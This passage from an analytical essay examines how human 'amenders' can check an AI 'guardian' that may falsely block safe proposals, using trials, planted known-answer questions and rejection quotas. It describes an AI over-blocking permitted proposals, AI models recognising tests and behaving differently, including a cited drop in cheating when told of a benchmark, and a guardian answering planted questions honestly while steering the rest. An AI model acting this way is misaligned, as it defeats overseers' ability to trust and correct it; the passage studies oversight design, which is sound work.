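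Trials help the amenders even more when the guardian relies on the default. At p = 0.30, the guardian can keep a ban by saying nothing. After a successful trial, the probability of danger is 7.9%, so the amenders adopt the proposal unless the guardian produces evidence against it. Their average gain rises from 0 to 0.14. Trials also show the results of proposals that the amenders would otherwise have rejected untested, which the guardian's ordinary record never does.

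All this assumes that a small trial can do only small harm. If one in ten of the accidents at p = 0.30 spread beyond the trial and caused the full loss of 9, the average result would be −0.08, and the amenders would do better to keep the ban. A leaked pathogen spreads as well from a small laboratory as from a large one, and nobody can withdraw published instructions for making it. Such cases are presumably common among the things a guardian forbids.

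Short trials can also miss slow or rare harm. Manski, in *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval*, notes that short drug trials measure early substitutes for the outcomes that matter. If lifting a ban would cause one disaster per thousand laboratory-years, a trial of ten laboratory-years has only a 1% chance of revealing it. Someone then has to say which early signs matter, and that may be the guardian.

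### Planted questions

The amenders could mix proposals they already know to be safe or dangerous in with the real ones. A guardian that blocks as many proposals as it can at p = 0.05 gives false warnings on 47.4% of safe proposals, so it has about a 0.2% chance of getting through ten planted safe proposals without a false warning.

Knowing the guardian's false-alarm rate doesn't by itself improve the amenders' average gain, so they need to combine the planted questions with a standard of proof. A 50% standard allows 50 false alarms on 950 safe proposals, or 5.3%. The amenders could agree to ignore warnings from a guardian whose false-alarm rate on the planted questions is higher than that.

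A guardian that recognises the planted proposals can assess those honestly and still steer the amenders on the rest. If it recognises 90% of them, the amenders need 62 planted safe proposals instead of five for a 95% chance of seeing a false warning, and no number is enough if it recognises them all.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, although the results depend on how researchers measure this. Changing which model wrote the examples of ordinary use could reorder the rankings. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

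Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look safe. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false objective changed the rate in the other direction. So the amenders may have more reason to hide what a planted question measures than the fact that it is a test.

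A newer model did change its behaviour when told only that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative. With one added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

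Anthropic's audits also suggest that models can recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. A guardian far more capable than these models, and familiar with its amenders' habits, would probably recognise most planted questions.

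### When only the guardian can interpret the results

A standard of proof is useless if the amenders cannot tell a 50% risk from a 10% risk, because the guardian can state the higher number. Requiring raw evidence does not help either if they cannot follow it, except for tallies and other claims simple enough to check. Tests that the amenders specify still help when they can read the result themselves, as on a meter, but not when the guardian has to interpret it for them.

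The amenders can still enforce a quota on rejections because anyone can count them, though a quota guarantees less. With a quota of 15% at p = 0.05, a guardian that shares the amenders' aims except for a preference for rejecting proposals would still reject the dangerous ones, for an average gain of 0.85. A guardian whose main aim was to stop safe proposals would use the whole quota on them, for an average gain of 0.35, which is less than the 0.50 from adopting everything.

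Trials and planted questions are the most reliable procedures, because an accident or a verdict that contradicts a known answer needs little interpretation. Planted questions require answers that the amenders found without the guardian, and the supply of these will shrink as human expertise declines. Completed trials could add to the supply, since they show which proposals were dangerous. But a guardian that enforces the rules would have watched those trials, so the amenders would have to disguise the proposals thoroughly before reusing them as planted questions.
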